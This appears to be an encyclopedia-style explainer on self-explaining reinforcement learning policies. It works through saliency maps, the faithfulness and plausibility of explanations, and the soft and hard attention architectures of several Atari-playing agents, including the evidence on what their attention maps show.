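# Self-explaining reinforcement learning policies: soft attention, learned belief maps, and whether attention explains

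## What is a self-explaining policy?

A self-explaining policy is a decision rule for an artificial agent that outputs, along with each action, a display meant to show what the action is based on. The display may be a map of the parts of an image used in the decision, a sketch of where the agent estimates objects to be, or a forecast of where an action will lead. Such policies are trained with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can understand a large neural network by looking at its parameters. Designers add the display so that people can see some of the basis for a decision while the agent is acting. However, a network can learn to produce a convincing display that has little to do with the action.

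### An agent that searches a grid

In a simple example, an agent searches for a target in a ten-by-ten grid. The *state* is the whole situation at one time step, here the positions of the agent and the target. The *actions* are moves of one cell north, south, east or west. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, a single number that is 1 if the move reaches the target, which ends the search, and 0 otherwise. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action. It may specify one action or give each of the four a probability.

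Late rewards count for less. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, and the agent learns to maximise the discounted total it can expect. The *Q-value* is that expected total for one action taken in one state, on the assumption that the agent follows its policy afterwards. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

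$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}r_{t+i}\,\Big|\,s_t=s,\;a_t=a\Big].$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target lies three cells to the east, and the agent heads straight for the target from its second move on. Going east earns the reward on the third move, so the Q-value of "east" is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Going west adds two moves, so the reward arrives on the fifth move and the Q-value of "west" is $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. An agent that knows its Q-values can take the action with the highest one.

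It has to learn them first. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent corrects its estimate after every move:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big).$$

Here $s'$ is the state the move led to and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The update moves the old estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Other agents learn the policy directly, using a network with two outputs. The first, called the actor, gives each action a raw score (a logit), and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The second, called the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead.

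So far the agent has known the full state. If it can see only its own cell and the eight around it, most of the time it sees nine empty cells, which look the same in the north-west corner as in the middle. This is *partial observability*, where the agent receives an observation that contains only part of the state and isn't enough to decide where to go next. A sensible searcher remembers where it has already looked. A recurrent network does something similar with a *hidden state*, a vector that it updates at every step from the previous vector and the new observation. The policy then depends on both the hidden state and the current observation.

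This makes the agent's behaviour hard to explain. The agent may turn north because it searched the south twenty steps ago, but the only trace of that search is in a vector of perhaps a few hundred unlabelled numbers. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) make a related point: a classifier treats each input separately, whereas an agent's next state depends on its last action, so explaining a single move may require referring to earlier moves or to a goal.

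### Explaining a policy from outside

There are broadly two ways to explain a policy. The first is to design the policy so that it is readable, or produces something readable, as it runs. This is called built-in, intrinsic or inherent explanation. The second is to apply a separate method to a finished policy, which gives a *post hoc* explanation. Post hoc methods are useful because they work on agents that somebody else has already trained. For agents that play from images, the standard post hoc method is perturbation saliency.

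Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed the usual version on agents that play Atari video games. The idea is to spoil a small part of the picture and measure how far the policy moves. For a pixel position $(i,j)$ in the current frame $I_t$, they mix the frame with a blurred copy of itself, $A(I_t)$, using a mask $M(i,j)$ that is strongest at that position and fades with distance:

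$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot(1-M(i,j))+A(I_t)\odot M(i,j).$$

They then run the network twice, once on the true sequence of frames and once with the last frame blurred at that spot, and compare the logits $\pi_u$:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2.$$

A large $S$ means the policy was relying on detail at that spot. The group repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs on their 80-by-80 frames, and overlaid the scores on the frame as a *saliency map*. Applying the same procedure to the critic's output gives a second map. They preferred a blur to the older method of pasting in a grey square because a square adds edges and colour that were not in the scene, while a blur only adds uncertainty about where things are.

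Their best evidence for the method is a test with a known answer. They added a strip of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded an expert agent's most probable move, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random hints. By the end of training, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the experimenters could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. This is an easy case because the cue sits in one place, and blurring it removes almost all the information the agent uses.

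If the grid agent leaves a room because it is empty, blurring the empty floor produces more empty floor, so the logits hardly change and the map stays dark there, even though the emptiness decided the move. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) object that saliency maps in general cannot reveal a decision based on what is absent from the frame. The blur also affects only the current frame, leaving intact whatever the network carried over from earlier frames. Greydanus and colleagues tried shrinking the memory vector by one per cent instead, and found that Pong and Breakout agents were most sensitive to this just before the ball met the paddle. They called the result preliminary, since the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

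### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations, and most of the later argument uses its definitions. An explanation is *plausible* to the degree that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. It can have either property without the other.

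Their example of plausibility alone is a text generator. Engineers take a trained model, attach a module that writes a sentence about each decision, and train the module on explanations that people wrote. For the grid agent, the module might print "I am going north because I have not looked there yet", as a human onlooker would. The training rewards only resemblance to human sentences, so the module would print the same sentence even if the agent were going north because it drifts that way whenever it sees nine empty cells.

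The Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues is an example of the reverse. It beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the ball was on its way, the saliency map marked little except the agent's own paddle, and hardly marked the ball. Few people would find this a convincing explanation of how to play Pong, but blurring the ball did barely change the policy's output. The researchers interpret this as the result of the ball and the opponent moving deterministically, so that the agent needs little from any single frame and has in effect learned a routine that exploits this one opponent. The map is faithful as far as blurring one frame can establish, but this test does not show how much information about the ball the agent retained from earlier frames.

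Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinion of an explanation is no evidence that it is faithful, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better performance by users is no evidence either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at spotting errors, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

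What would count as evidence is harder to say. They find three assumptions beneath the tests that researchers actually run:

- two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way;
- a model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar;
- some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently of the rest.

They do not vouch for any of these, and the third looks doubtful for a network that responds to combinations. They also think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or over a given region of inputs, than to treat faithfulness as all or nothing. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" because every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it misleads.

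Jacovi and Goldberg argue that inherent interpretability is a claim that has to pass the same tests as a post hoc method. They dispute the view, which they trace to a 2018 paper by Rudin, that inherently interpretable models give more faithful explanations by design.

### Where "self-explaining" comes from

The term had a demanding sense when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, used it for a class of classifiers. They began from linear regression, which people can read because each feature makes a separate contribution equal to its value times a fixed coefficient. Their network keeps that form and lets the coefficients vary with the input:

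$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

Each $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly a *concept*, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit, is present in the input, and each $\theta_i(x)$ is that concept's *relevance weight*, which can be positive or negative. The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts with their weights. The network's output is the sum of the products $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$, so the explanation uses the same concepts and weights as the computation.

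The form alone guarantees nothing, and the two authors are candid about it: with unrestricted weights the model is about as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable. It is easy to see why. For any function $f$ whatever, one could set $\theta_1(x)=f(x)/h_1(x)$ wherever $h_1(x)$ is not zero, set all the other weights to zero, and credit the whole prediction to the first concept. To rule out tricks of this kind they require the weights to change slowly as the concepts change, so that near any given input the network behaves like a linear model with those weights as its true coefficients. In training they add a penalty on the gap between the actual gradient of the output and the gradient that the weights imply,

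$$\mathcal{L}_\theta=\big\|\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J^h_x(x)\big\|,$$

where $J^h_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. They also require that the concepts be few and that people can interpret them. That last condition they leave to the application; in their own experiments they showed each learned concept through the training examples that activate it most.

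They wanted explanations to have three properties. *Explicitness* means that people can understand the explanation immediately. *Faithfulness* means that the weights track real importance, which they tested by setting one coefficient to zero at a time and checking whether the probability of the predicted class fell in proportion. *Stability* means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Their networks were much more stable than the post hoc methods they compared. When they added faint noise to a digit, the maps from those methods changed visibly, even though the prediction moved by no more than one part in ten thousand. Accuracy on the MNIST set of handwritten digits fell slightly, from 99.11 per cent without the penalty to 98.7 per cent with the heaviest penalty they tried.

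This is about as strong as a built-in guarantee gets, but deep networks compute both the concepts and the weights, and the explanation doesn't show how. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested several later self-explaining networks for graph data with different measures of faithfulness and found limitations in both the networks and the measures.

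Applied to policies, "self-explaining" usually means far less. A policy tends to get the label if it produces any display at all. No sum ties the display to the action, and often no training penalty does either. An attention map shows the weight each location received, but not how a recurrent network then transforms the weighted average. A predicted map of the surroundings may come from an *auxiliary head*, an extra output trained to predict something other than the action or its value. In the simplest arrangement, deleting that head after training would not change any of the policy's actions. Many self-explaining policies show at most what information they use, not how they use it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola noted the same gap in an earlier text classifier by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, which selects a few words and passes them to a complex network.

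### Three things to ask of a policy

When the grid agent turns north at a junction, an observer might ask three questions. The first is what the agent *drew on*, meaning which visible or remembered cells went into the decision. People can answer this if the policy's information has to pass through a channel they can inspect. The attention agent of Mott and colleagues is the usual example, though they warn that its maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story". The second question is what the agent *believes is there*, such as whether the target is behind the north wall. Some designs decode a map of the surroundings, including unseen parts, from the hidden state. The third is what the agent *expects to follow*, meaning which cells it expects to cross if it goes north and how they differ from those it expects to cross if it goes south. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) shows such a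 difference by placing maps of expected outcomes for two actions side by side.

Knowing one answer doesn't necessarily give the others. An agent may attend to a doorway while its predicted map places the target elsewhere, and a correct forecast of its path doesn't show which pixels prompted a turn. An attention map is unfaithful if the highlighted regions could change without affecting the action. A map of believed surroundings can be accurate about the world and still be unfaithful if the policy never uses that information.

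*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in the social sciences, reports that people explain intentional behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, and judge an explanation senseless when these do not fit together. A display of a policy's "beliefs" or "expectations" therefore seems more plausible to human readers from the start. In a policy, however, "belief" is shorthand for a prediction that some part of the network outputs, and it takes an experiment to find out whether that prediction affects the policy's actions as a person's belief would affect theirs.

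### The alternatives

Displays of this kind are a small part of a large field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain. It lists 176 that explain the policy as a whole, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain sequences of moves.

The most thorough policy-level alternative is to do without the opaque network. In 54 of the works, the policy itself, or a layer of it, has a readable form such as a decision tree, a set of rules, an equation or a short program. For a task like balancing a pole on a cart, where the state is a handful of meaningful numbers, a small tree can be the entire policy, so the explanation is the policy itself. Another 34 works train a readable *surrogate*, a second model that imitates the network. The surrogate may reach the same action in a different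 way, so it may not show how the network computes it. Trees over raw pixels are harder to interpret, so some surrogate methods first convert the image into a list of objects.

Self-explaining policies mostly explain single actions, a category Saulières divides into *feature importance* (54 works) and *expected outcomes* (31). Saulières classes the 15 works on attention agents as saliency maps, along with ten perturbation methods, including that of Greydanus and colleagues, and seven gradient methods. The grouping makes sense for a viewer, because all of these methods produce a heat map laid over the frame, but it hides the fact that a perturbation map is measured on a finished policy, while an attention map consists of numbers the policy used to compute its action. Maps of expected outcomes belong to the second category. Displays of what the agent believes is currently around it have no category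 of their own, although a few works that combine both kinds of explanation draw on the agent's observations or beliefs.

Direct comparisons of these methods are scarce. Of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as squarely within the field, 55 compare their explanations with those of another explanation method for reinforcement learning.

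## How does soft attention work inside a policy?

Soft attention is a weighted average. A policy that works from images usually begins with a convolutional network, which turns the frame into a coarse grid and gives each cell a vector describing that part of the picture. An attention layer then assigns every cell a positive weight, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on the weighted sum of the vectors. An attention map shows these weights drawn over the frame. The policy already computes the weights to choose its action, so the map takes almost no extra computation.

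Suppose the grid has four cells and each vector is a single number. The layer first gives the cells logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0. The softmax function raises $e$ to each logit and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. If the cells hold the values 1, 10, 0 and 0, the output is

$$0.81\times 1+0.11\times 10+0.04\times 0+0.04\times 0\approx 1.91.$$

The second cell supplies about 1.10 of the 1.91 and the first only 0.81, even though the map would show the first cell as bright and the second as dim. A weight sets the share of a cell's vector that gets through, so a cell with a low weight can still contribute more than one with a high weight if the values in its vector are large enough.

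### The attention agent of 2019

The agent that Mott and colleagues trained on 57 Atari games does the same thing on a larger grid. A frame of 210 by 160 colour pixels first enters a "vision core" of convolutional layers followed by a convolutional LSTM. (An LSTM, or "long short-term memory", is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its hidden state keeps. A convolutional LSTM keeps a separate memory for each cell of a grid.) The vision core outputs a grid of 540 cells (27 by 20), with 128 numbers in each.

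The agent splits these numbers in two. Eight of them form the cell's *key*, which determines how strongly the cell matches a query, and the other 120 form its *value*, which is what the cell can pass on. To both, the agent attaches the same 64 numbers encoding the cell's position. This *spatial basis* is fixed and does not depend on the frame. Each of its channels is a product of two waves, for example

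$$S_{i,j,(u,v)}=\cos(\pi u i/h)\cos(\pi v j/w),$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the cell's row and column, $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the grid, and $u$ and $v$ are frequencies. A channel that varies slowly from top to bottom is positive near the top of the grid and negative near the bottom, so a query with a large positive number in that channel favours the upper part of the screen.

The queries come from a second LSTM, which makes the decisions. A small network takes this LSTM's hidden state from the previous time step and outputs four queries,

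$$q^1,\dots,q^4=Q_\psi\big(s_{\text{LSTM}}(t-1)\big),$$

each with 72 numbers, to match the 8 + 64 in a key. The current frame has no influence on them. The agent then takes the inner product of each query with the key in every cell, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A softmax over the whole grid turns these logits into weights, and the weighted sum of the values is the *answer* to the query:

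$$\tilde A^n_{i,j}=\sum_l q^n_l K_{i,j,l},\qquad A^n_{i,j}=\frac{\exp(\tilde A^n_{i,j})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(\tilde A^n_{i',j'})},\qquad a^n_c=\sum_{i,j}A^n_{i,j}V_{i,j,c}.$$

Here $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values with their position numbers attached, and $A^n$ is the attention map for query $n$. A query, its map and its answer together form an *attention head*. The four answers go through a small network into the decision LSTM, together with the four queries, the last action and the last reward. Further small networks compute the action logits and an estimate of future reward from the LSTM's output.

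Every step is differentiable, so training on the game's rewards can adjust the whole network at once, and nobody has to label which parts of the screen matter. The agent reached a median score of 407 per cent across the 57 games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player 100. A deeper network without attention reached 285 per cent, although it beat the attention agent on several games, including Breakout.

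The researchers also tested whether the queries need to come from memory by training two variants on seven games. In one, the queries were learned constants, which they compare to *Multi-focus Attention Network for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an earlier design with several attention layers in parallel. The other had no queries, and the weight of a cell depended only on the length of its key. Median scores fell from 541 per cent to about 275 per cent for both. The exception was Seaquest, where the variants did substantially better than the original. The researchers attribute this to enemies that appear in a very regular pattern, so that the game requires little sequential decision-making.

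### Why the sum is a bottleneck

The sum reduces the agent's 540 value vectors to four averages, which must hold everything the policy uses from the current frame. The sum also discards the arrangement of the cells. If two cells in the small example trade places, taking their logits and values with them, the output is still 1.91. The agent therefore attaches position codes to the values. The answer then contains an average of the position codes of the heavily weighted cells, and the LSTM can use it to recover roughly where an object was.

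Averaging also blurs information. If two enemies at opposite edges of the screen get equal weight, the averaged position code matches neither enemy's position. Training therefore favours concentrated maps, at least where exact position matters. In single frames from Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, Mott and colleagues found some heads with sharp peaks and others spread widely. A wide map can still preserve some information, because the network can put different kinds of information in separate value channels, which are summed separately.

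The bottleneck applies only to information from the current frame. The decision LSTM has its own 256-unit hidden state, and the current attention map doesn't show what that state contains. If a ghost had a high weight ten frames ago and the agent turns away from it now, the current map may have low weights where the ghost was. The last action and reward also reach the LSTM without passing through the attention layer.

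### Telling "what" from "where"

Because a key has a content part and a position part, every logit is a sum of two terms:

$$\tilde A_{i,j}=\underbrace{\sum_{l=1}^{8}q_l K_{i,j,l}}_{\text{what}}+\underbrace{\sum_{l=1}^{64}q_{8+l}\,S_{i,j,l}}_{\text{where}}.$$

For a given query, the "what" term depends on the picture, and the "where" term depends only on the cell's position. If the last 64 entries of the query are zero, it gives weight to a certain kind of object wherever it is, and the position channels of the answer encode the object's location. If the first eight entries are zero instead, the query selects a location, and the content channels of the answer encode what is there. Most queries can mix the two, for example to search for enemies in the top left corner.

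The softmax exponentiates the logits, so a difference of log 10 between the "what" and "where" terms amounts to a factor of ten in the weight. Mott and colleagues colour a cell red if the "what" term is larger by at least that much, blue if the "where" term is, and a paler shade in between. They then scale the colour by the cell's attention weight. In a racing game, some heads were mostly red and others mostly blue.

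The separation is imperfect. The researchers acknowledge that the convolutional layers may encode some position in the eight content numbers. Also, adding the same constant to all the logits does not change a softmax's output. If the "what" term rose by the same amount in every cell, the weights would stay the same while all the colours moved towards red. The colours are therefore a better guide to differences between cells on one map than to whether a whole query is about content or location.

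### The Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network, soft and hard

Four years earlier, Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*, had added attention to the deep Q-network (DQN), the standard network for estimating Q-values from Atari frames. Their convolutional layers output 49 vectors $v^1_t,\dots,v^{49}_t$ on a 7-by-7 grid. A small network $g$ scores each vector together with the previous hidden state, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted sum

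$$z_t=\sum_{i=1}^{49}g(v^i_t,h_{t-1})\,v^i_t$$

goes into an LSTM that feeds the Q-values. There are no separate keys and values, so the weights multiply the same vectors they come from. There is no spatial basis either.

On Seaquest, the soft version averaged 7,263 points against 1,284 for the plain DQN, and on Gopher 5,356 against 1,976, with about half as many parameters. But on Breakout it averaged 11 against 241. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that they had trained the LSTM on sequences that were too short. Lengthening them from four steps to ten helped, but the agent still scored well below the DQN. The lack of a spatial basis may also have contributed, because returning a ball depends on exactly where it is, but they did not test this.

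They also built a *hard* version, which treats the same 49 weights as probabilities, draws one cell at random, and passes on only that cell's vector. In the four-cell example, a hard layer would output 1 on 81 per cent of draws, 10 on 11 per cent, and 0 on the rest. The soft layer's output of 1.91 is the average over those draws.

A random draw has no gradient, so Sorokin and colleagues trained the selection by reinforcement, making a location more probable if high reward followed its selection and less probable if low reward did. This signal is noisy, so to steady it they used the soft sum half the time and started the convolutional layers from the trained soft agent's weights. Even so, the hard version scored lower in four of the five games. On Seaquest it earned 3,005 points and never learned that the submarine must surface for air. *Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments*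 (2016) also notes the missing gradient as a drawback of random selection, and uses soft attention in its own Q-network.

### Masks that keep the grid

Many later designs multiply the features in each cell by that cell's weight, then pass on the whole grid instead of summing over it. This preserves each feature's location for the later layers without a spatial basis.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, did this with Rainbow, a much improved DQN. Their region-sensitive Rainbow computes two maps, $P_1$ and $P_2$, from the image features $I$ alone, with no query and no memory beyond the last four frames. It multiplies the features by each map and adds the results. The researchers call the region that each map ranks highest a "gaze", and interpret the two gazes separately, one as tracking the player's character and the other as tracking whatever else matters.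 But both maps multiply the same features, so

$$F=P_1\odot I+P_2\odot I=(P_1+P_2)\odot I.$$

The later layers receive only the sum of the maps, so information about which gaze a region came from is lost. The published pictures show every pixel that could affect the highest score in a map, not the weights themselves. The researchers find these pixels by computing gradients back to the frame.

Region-sensitive Rainbow beat the group's own run of Rainbow in seven of eight games and tied in Pong. The biggest gain, 555 per cent in Space Invaders, is largely due to a weak baseline. The group's run of Rainbow scored 3,001 in that game, while the original Rainbow paper reported 18,789. The gain over the published score is 5 per cent.

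A mask restricts little if its weights are spread out. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues rebuilt this agent in 2019 with a different learning algorithm. They point out that after several rounds of downsampling, even a small, diffuse mask can cover every pixel of the input. They added a penalty on the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is zero when one cell has all the weight and highest when all cells have equal weight. The weights in the four-cell example have an entropy of 0.67, out of a maximum of 1.39. In every game except one, where no agent learned to play well, at least one penalty strength made the maps visibly more concentrated without hurting the score.

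Attention weights do not have to add up to one. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) uses a SoftPlus function, which only makes them positive, and reports that the resulting maps match recordings of human players' eye movements better than chance. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) uses a sigmoid, which sets each weight independently between 0 and 1. Raising one weight therefore doesn't lower the others, and a mask can let the whole screen through, as one nearly did at the start of a game of Ms. Pac-Man. The agent has one mask for the actor and another for the critic, so a viewer can compare the regions used to choose the action with those used to estimate future reward. With both masks, the mean score on Seaquest rose from 2,728 to 6,702, because only this agent learned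 to refill its oxygen. In Breakout and Beamrider it did slightly worse than the agent without masks.

Itaya and colleagues then replaced the actor's mask $M$ with $1-M$ in the trained agent. Mean scores fell by more than 90 per cent in all six games, and in Ms. Pac-Man the agent did worse than random play. The policy clearly depends on its mask. But inverting the mask is a crude test, because it also passes the later layers background features that the mask had learned to suppress. Part of the drop in scores may come from this unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the regions the mask had highlighted.

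*Gaze on the Prize* (2025), a design for robot manipulation, restricts the attention map to a single bell-shaped window. The network sets only the window's centre, widths and tilt. The map is easy to read, but it cannot highlight two distant objects without also highlighting the space between them.

*Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) addresses a different problem. The bright spot on an attention map may not lie over the pixels it stands for, because the windows in an ordinary convolutional network overlap and one object can show up in several cells. In the agent of Mott and colleagues, neighbouring cells are eight pixels apart, but each draws on a patch at least 20 pixels wide. Pham and Cangelosi compute their mask from convolutions that do not overlap, so each cell corresponds to its own block of pixels. They put ordinary overlapping layers after the mask to help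 the agent learn.

Across 57 games, their agent scored higher than the same design with overlapping convolutions on one of two averages (157 per cent of human level against 146) and lower on the other (944 against 955). It also scored somewhat higher than the 2019 agent on the six games they compared. From their own inspection, they judge its maps clearer in every game, but they did not measure how far the bright spots were displaced. The exact match between cells and pixels makes the display more accurate about where the weighted features come from. The maps also look more sensible, but that bears on their plausibility rather than their accuracy.

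### Self-attention

In self-attention, the queries come from the image too. Each location has its own query, which is matched against the keys of all the other locations, and receives its own weighted sum. The output has the same shape as the input. Self-attention helps the policy relate distant objects, but it produces a separate attention map for each location instead of one for the whole decision.

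Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, inserted such a layer between the first two convolutional layers of a policy network. The main version beat the same network without attention (the baseline) in five of ten Atari games, with large gains in Demon Attack and Asterix. It adds the attention layer's output to the original features, so all of those features still reach the next layer. When the researchers removed this bypass and passed on only the attention output, the agent beat the baseline in just two games. With two such layers, it beat the baseline in one game and scored 5,510 in Demon Attack, compared with the baseline's 222,650.

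The paper's pictures come from a gradient method applied to the last layer of the network, which makes them post hoc explanations of a policy that happens to contain attention. The paper describes them as a faithful visualisation of the policy, but they do not show its attention weights.

### Attention over returns

The weights can also fall on something other than the image. Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, compress the entire input into one vector $h(s)$ of 256 numbers. For each action they store 20 learned keys, and each key has a fixed return $v_i$ attached, drawn at random between −25 and 25 before training. The Q-value is

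$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i w^a_i(s)\,v_i,\qquad w^a_i(s)=\frac{\exp(h(s)\cdot h^a_i)}{\sum_j\exp(h(s)\cdot h^a_j)}.$$

If "left" has a weight of 0.8 on a return of 20 and 0.2 on a return of −5, its Q-value is 15. The weights and returns fully determine the Q-value, much as concepts and relevance weights determine the output of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's classifiers. They do not show which part of the screen led to the prediction, because $h(s)$ combines information from the whole screen.

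To find out what the keys stand for, Annasamy and Sycara trained the network to reconstruct frames from $h(s)$, then used the same decoder to turn the keys into pictures. For Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures showed yellow blobs in various places, apparently remembered positions of the player. If the pictures captured what the keys do, choosing actions by how closely the current frame resembles them should reproduce the agent's choices. It did so about 31 per cent of the time at best, compared with 11 per cent by chance. The pictures also prompted the researchers to place an extra pellet beside a route from training, and the agent went past without eating it. Giving reconstruction more weight in training improved the pictures but lowered Ms. Pac-Man scores by about 45 per cent.

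### What a low weight guarantees

The designs differ most in what follows from a dark region on the map.

| Design | What sets the weights | What the weights multiply | What a weight near zero means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mott and colleagues | Previous hidden state, matched with keys from the frame | Values, summed over the grid | The cell adds little to the answer, unless its value is large |
| Sorokin and colleagues, soft | Frame features and previous hidden state | The same features, summed over the grid | As above |
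| Sorokin and colleagues, hard | The same, used as probabilities | Nothing; one cell's vector passes | The vector is unlikely to pass, and if not drawn it is lost |
| Yang and colleagues | Frame features | Features, left in place | The features shrink, but later layers can enlarge them |
| Itaya and colleagues | Frame features and the vision layers' memory | Features of the actor or the critic | The features shrink for that output only |
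| Pham and Cangelosi | Frame features | Features, left in place | A known block of pixels shrinks |
| Manchin and colleagues | Every pair of locations | Features, then added to the originals | Nothing is withheld in the main version |
| Annasamy and Sycara | The encoded frame, matched with learned keys | Fixed returns | That return counts little; no region is excluded |

A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so in any soft design the faint weights could together affect the output. Mott and colleagues tested this on their trained agents in four games. They set every weight below a tenth of the largest in its map to zero and scaled up the rest to sum to one. Scores did not get worse. In the four-cell example, the same cut removes the two weights of 0.04 and moves the output from 1.91 to 2.07. The result is good evidence that these agents did not rely on the faint parts of their maps, but the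 architecture does not guarantee this for other agents or games.

A cell can also affect the action by becoming dark. Suppose the third cell in the example contains an object that raises its logit from 0 to 3, while its value stays at 0. The weights become about 0.46, 0.06, 0.46 and 0.02, and the output is 1.08. When the object disappears, the output returns to 1.91. The only change was in a cell that is now almost black on the map, and the network had to process that cell to give it a low weight.

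This holds for hard attention too. In Sorokin and colleagues' hard version, the network scores all 49 cells before it draws one, so the contents of the discarded cells still influence which cell it selects. The discarded cells' vectors never reach the LSTM, however, which is a stronger guarantee than any soft mask gives.

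## What have attention maps shown about trained agents?

Mott and colleagues trained a separate attention agent on each of 57 Atari games and watched where its attention fell as it played. They also ran four experiments to test whether the maps were accurate and how much the attention layer contributed. The scores were measured, but most of the claims about strategy come from people looking at selected frames and videos.

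### Scores on 57 games

The attention agent had a median score of 407.1 per cent of human level. A deeper feedforward baseline without attention, which chose actions directly from the image features, had a median of 284.5 per cent. A recurrent baseline, also without attention, passed the features through an LSTM before choosing actions and had a median of 45.0 per cent.

The medians make the attention agent look more dominant than it was. In the game-by-game results, it beat the feedforward baseline in 26 games, lost to it in 26 and tied in five. In some of the games it lost, it had barely learned to play:

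| Game | Feedforward | Recurrent | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 39.8% | 353.6% | 1,844.3% |
| Amidar | 50.9% | 2.7% | 1,138.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 195.9% | 6.4% | 442.8% |
| Breakout | 2,963.5% | 2,917.4% | 2,284.2% |
| Chopper Command | 5,885.2% | 8,622.1% | 12.3% |
| Battle Zone | 151.9% | 216.2% | 2.1% |
| Tennis | 307.4% | 153.5% | 0.7% |
| Kangaroo | 178.9% | 174.1% | 0.6% |

The recurrent baseline is a weak yardstick, because it scored below 10 per cent in 20 of the games.

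Peer reviewers of the paper by Mott and colleagues noticed the failures. One argued that the agent should do at least as well as a network without attention, since it could always spread its attention evenly over the screen. In a reply that NeurIPS published, the researchers answered that spreading attention evenly averages the whole grid together and blurs the local detail that the agent needs. They also suspected that attention makes it harder to learn from rewards, because the agent can connect a reward with something on the screen only if it is already attending to the right place. They did not test either explanation.

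Another reviewer asked whether the maps gave any hint why the agent did so badly at Chopper Command and James Bond. The researchers did not answer this in their reply, and what they said about Chopper Command came from reasoning about the architecture, not from the maps. This is a pity, because an explanation ought to help diagnose failures.

The scores also come from a single group's experiments. Lovering (2019) rebuilt the agent for a reproducibility challenge, but his write-up, *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, covers the code and gives no game scores.

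### Patterns in the maps

In most games, the bright areas of the attention maps fell on the player's character, enemies and power-ups. They also fell on the displayed score, which the researchers link to the agent's estimate of future reward.

In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, both maze games seen from above, the bright area extended from the player along one possible route through the corridors and then another. Mott and colleagues call this forward planning or scanning. They report that when a ghost was on a route, either the attention traced a different route or the agent took one.

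They call a second pattern a "trip-wire". In Space Invaders, two bright spots stayed on either side of the player's ship, and when a bullet crossed one of them, the ship moved the other way. In Breakout, the attention first spread around the ball and then narrowed to a line on its path. Once the ball crossed the line, the paddle moved towards it.

The researchers applied their "what" and "where" colouring to Enduro, a racing game. One head attended to the horizon using a mixture of the two, then switched to mostly "what" as it followed a car that had appeared. Another used mostly "where" and stayed on the stretch of road just ahead of the player, like a trip-wire. A third used "what" to follow mostly the player's own car and the score.

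Each of these descriptions combines an observation with an interpretation. Anybody can check against the video that the bright area ran along a corridor, but it is an interpretation to say that the agent was considering the route. Similarly, the ship may have moved when a bullet reached the bright spot, but this doesn't show that the crossing triggered the move. An experimenter could test this by pasting in some bullets that cross the spot and others that stop just short of it, and counting how often the ship moves in each case. Mott and colleagues report no such counts. They are fairly careful in their claims, warning that the maps may not tell the whole story but writing that they "do expose some of the strategies used by the model".

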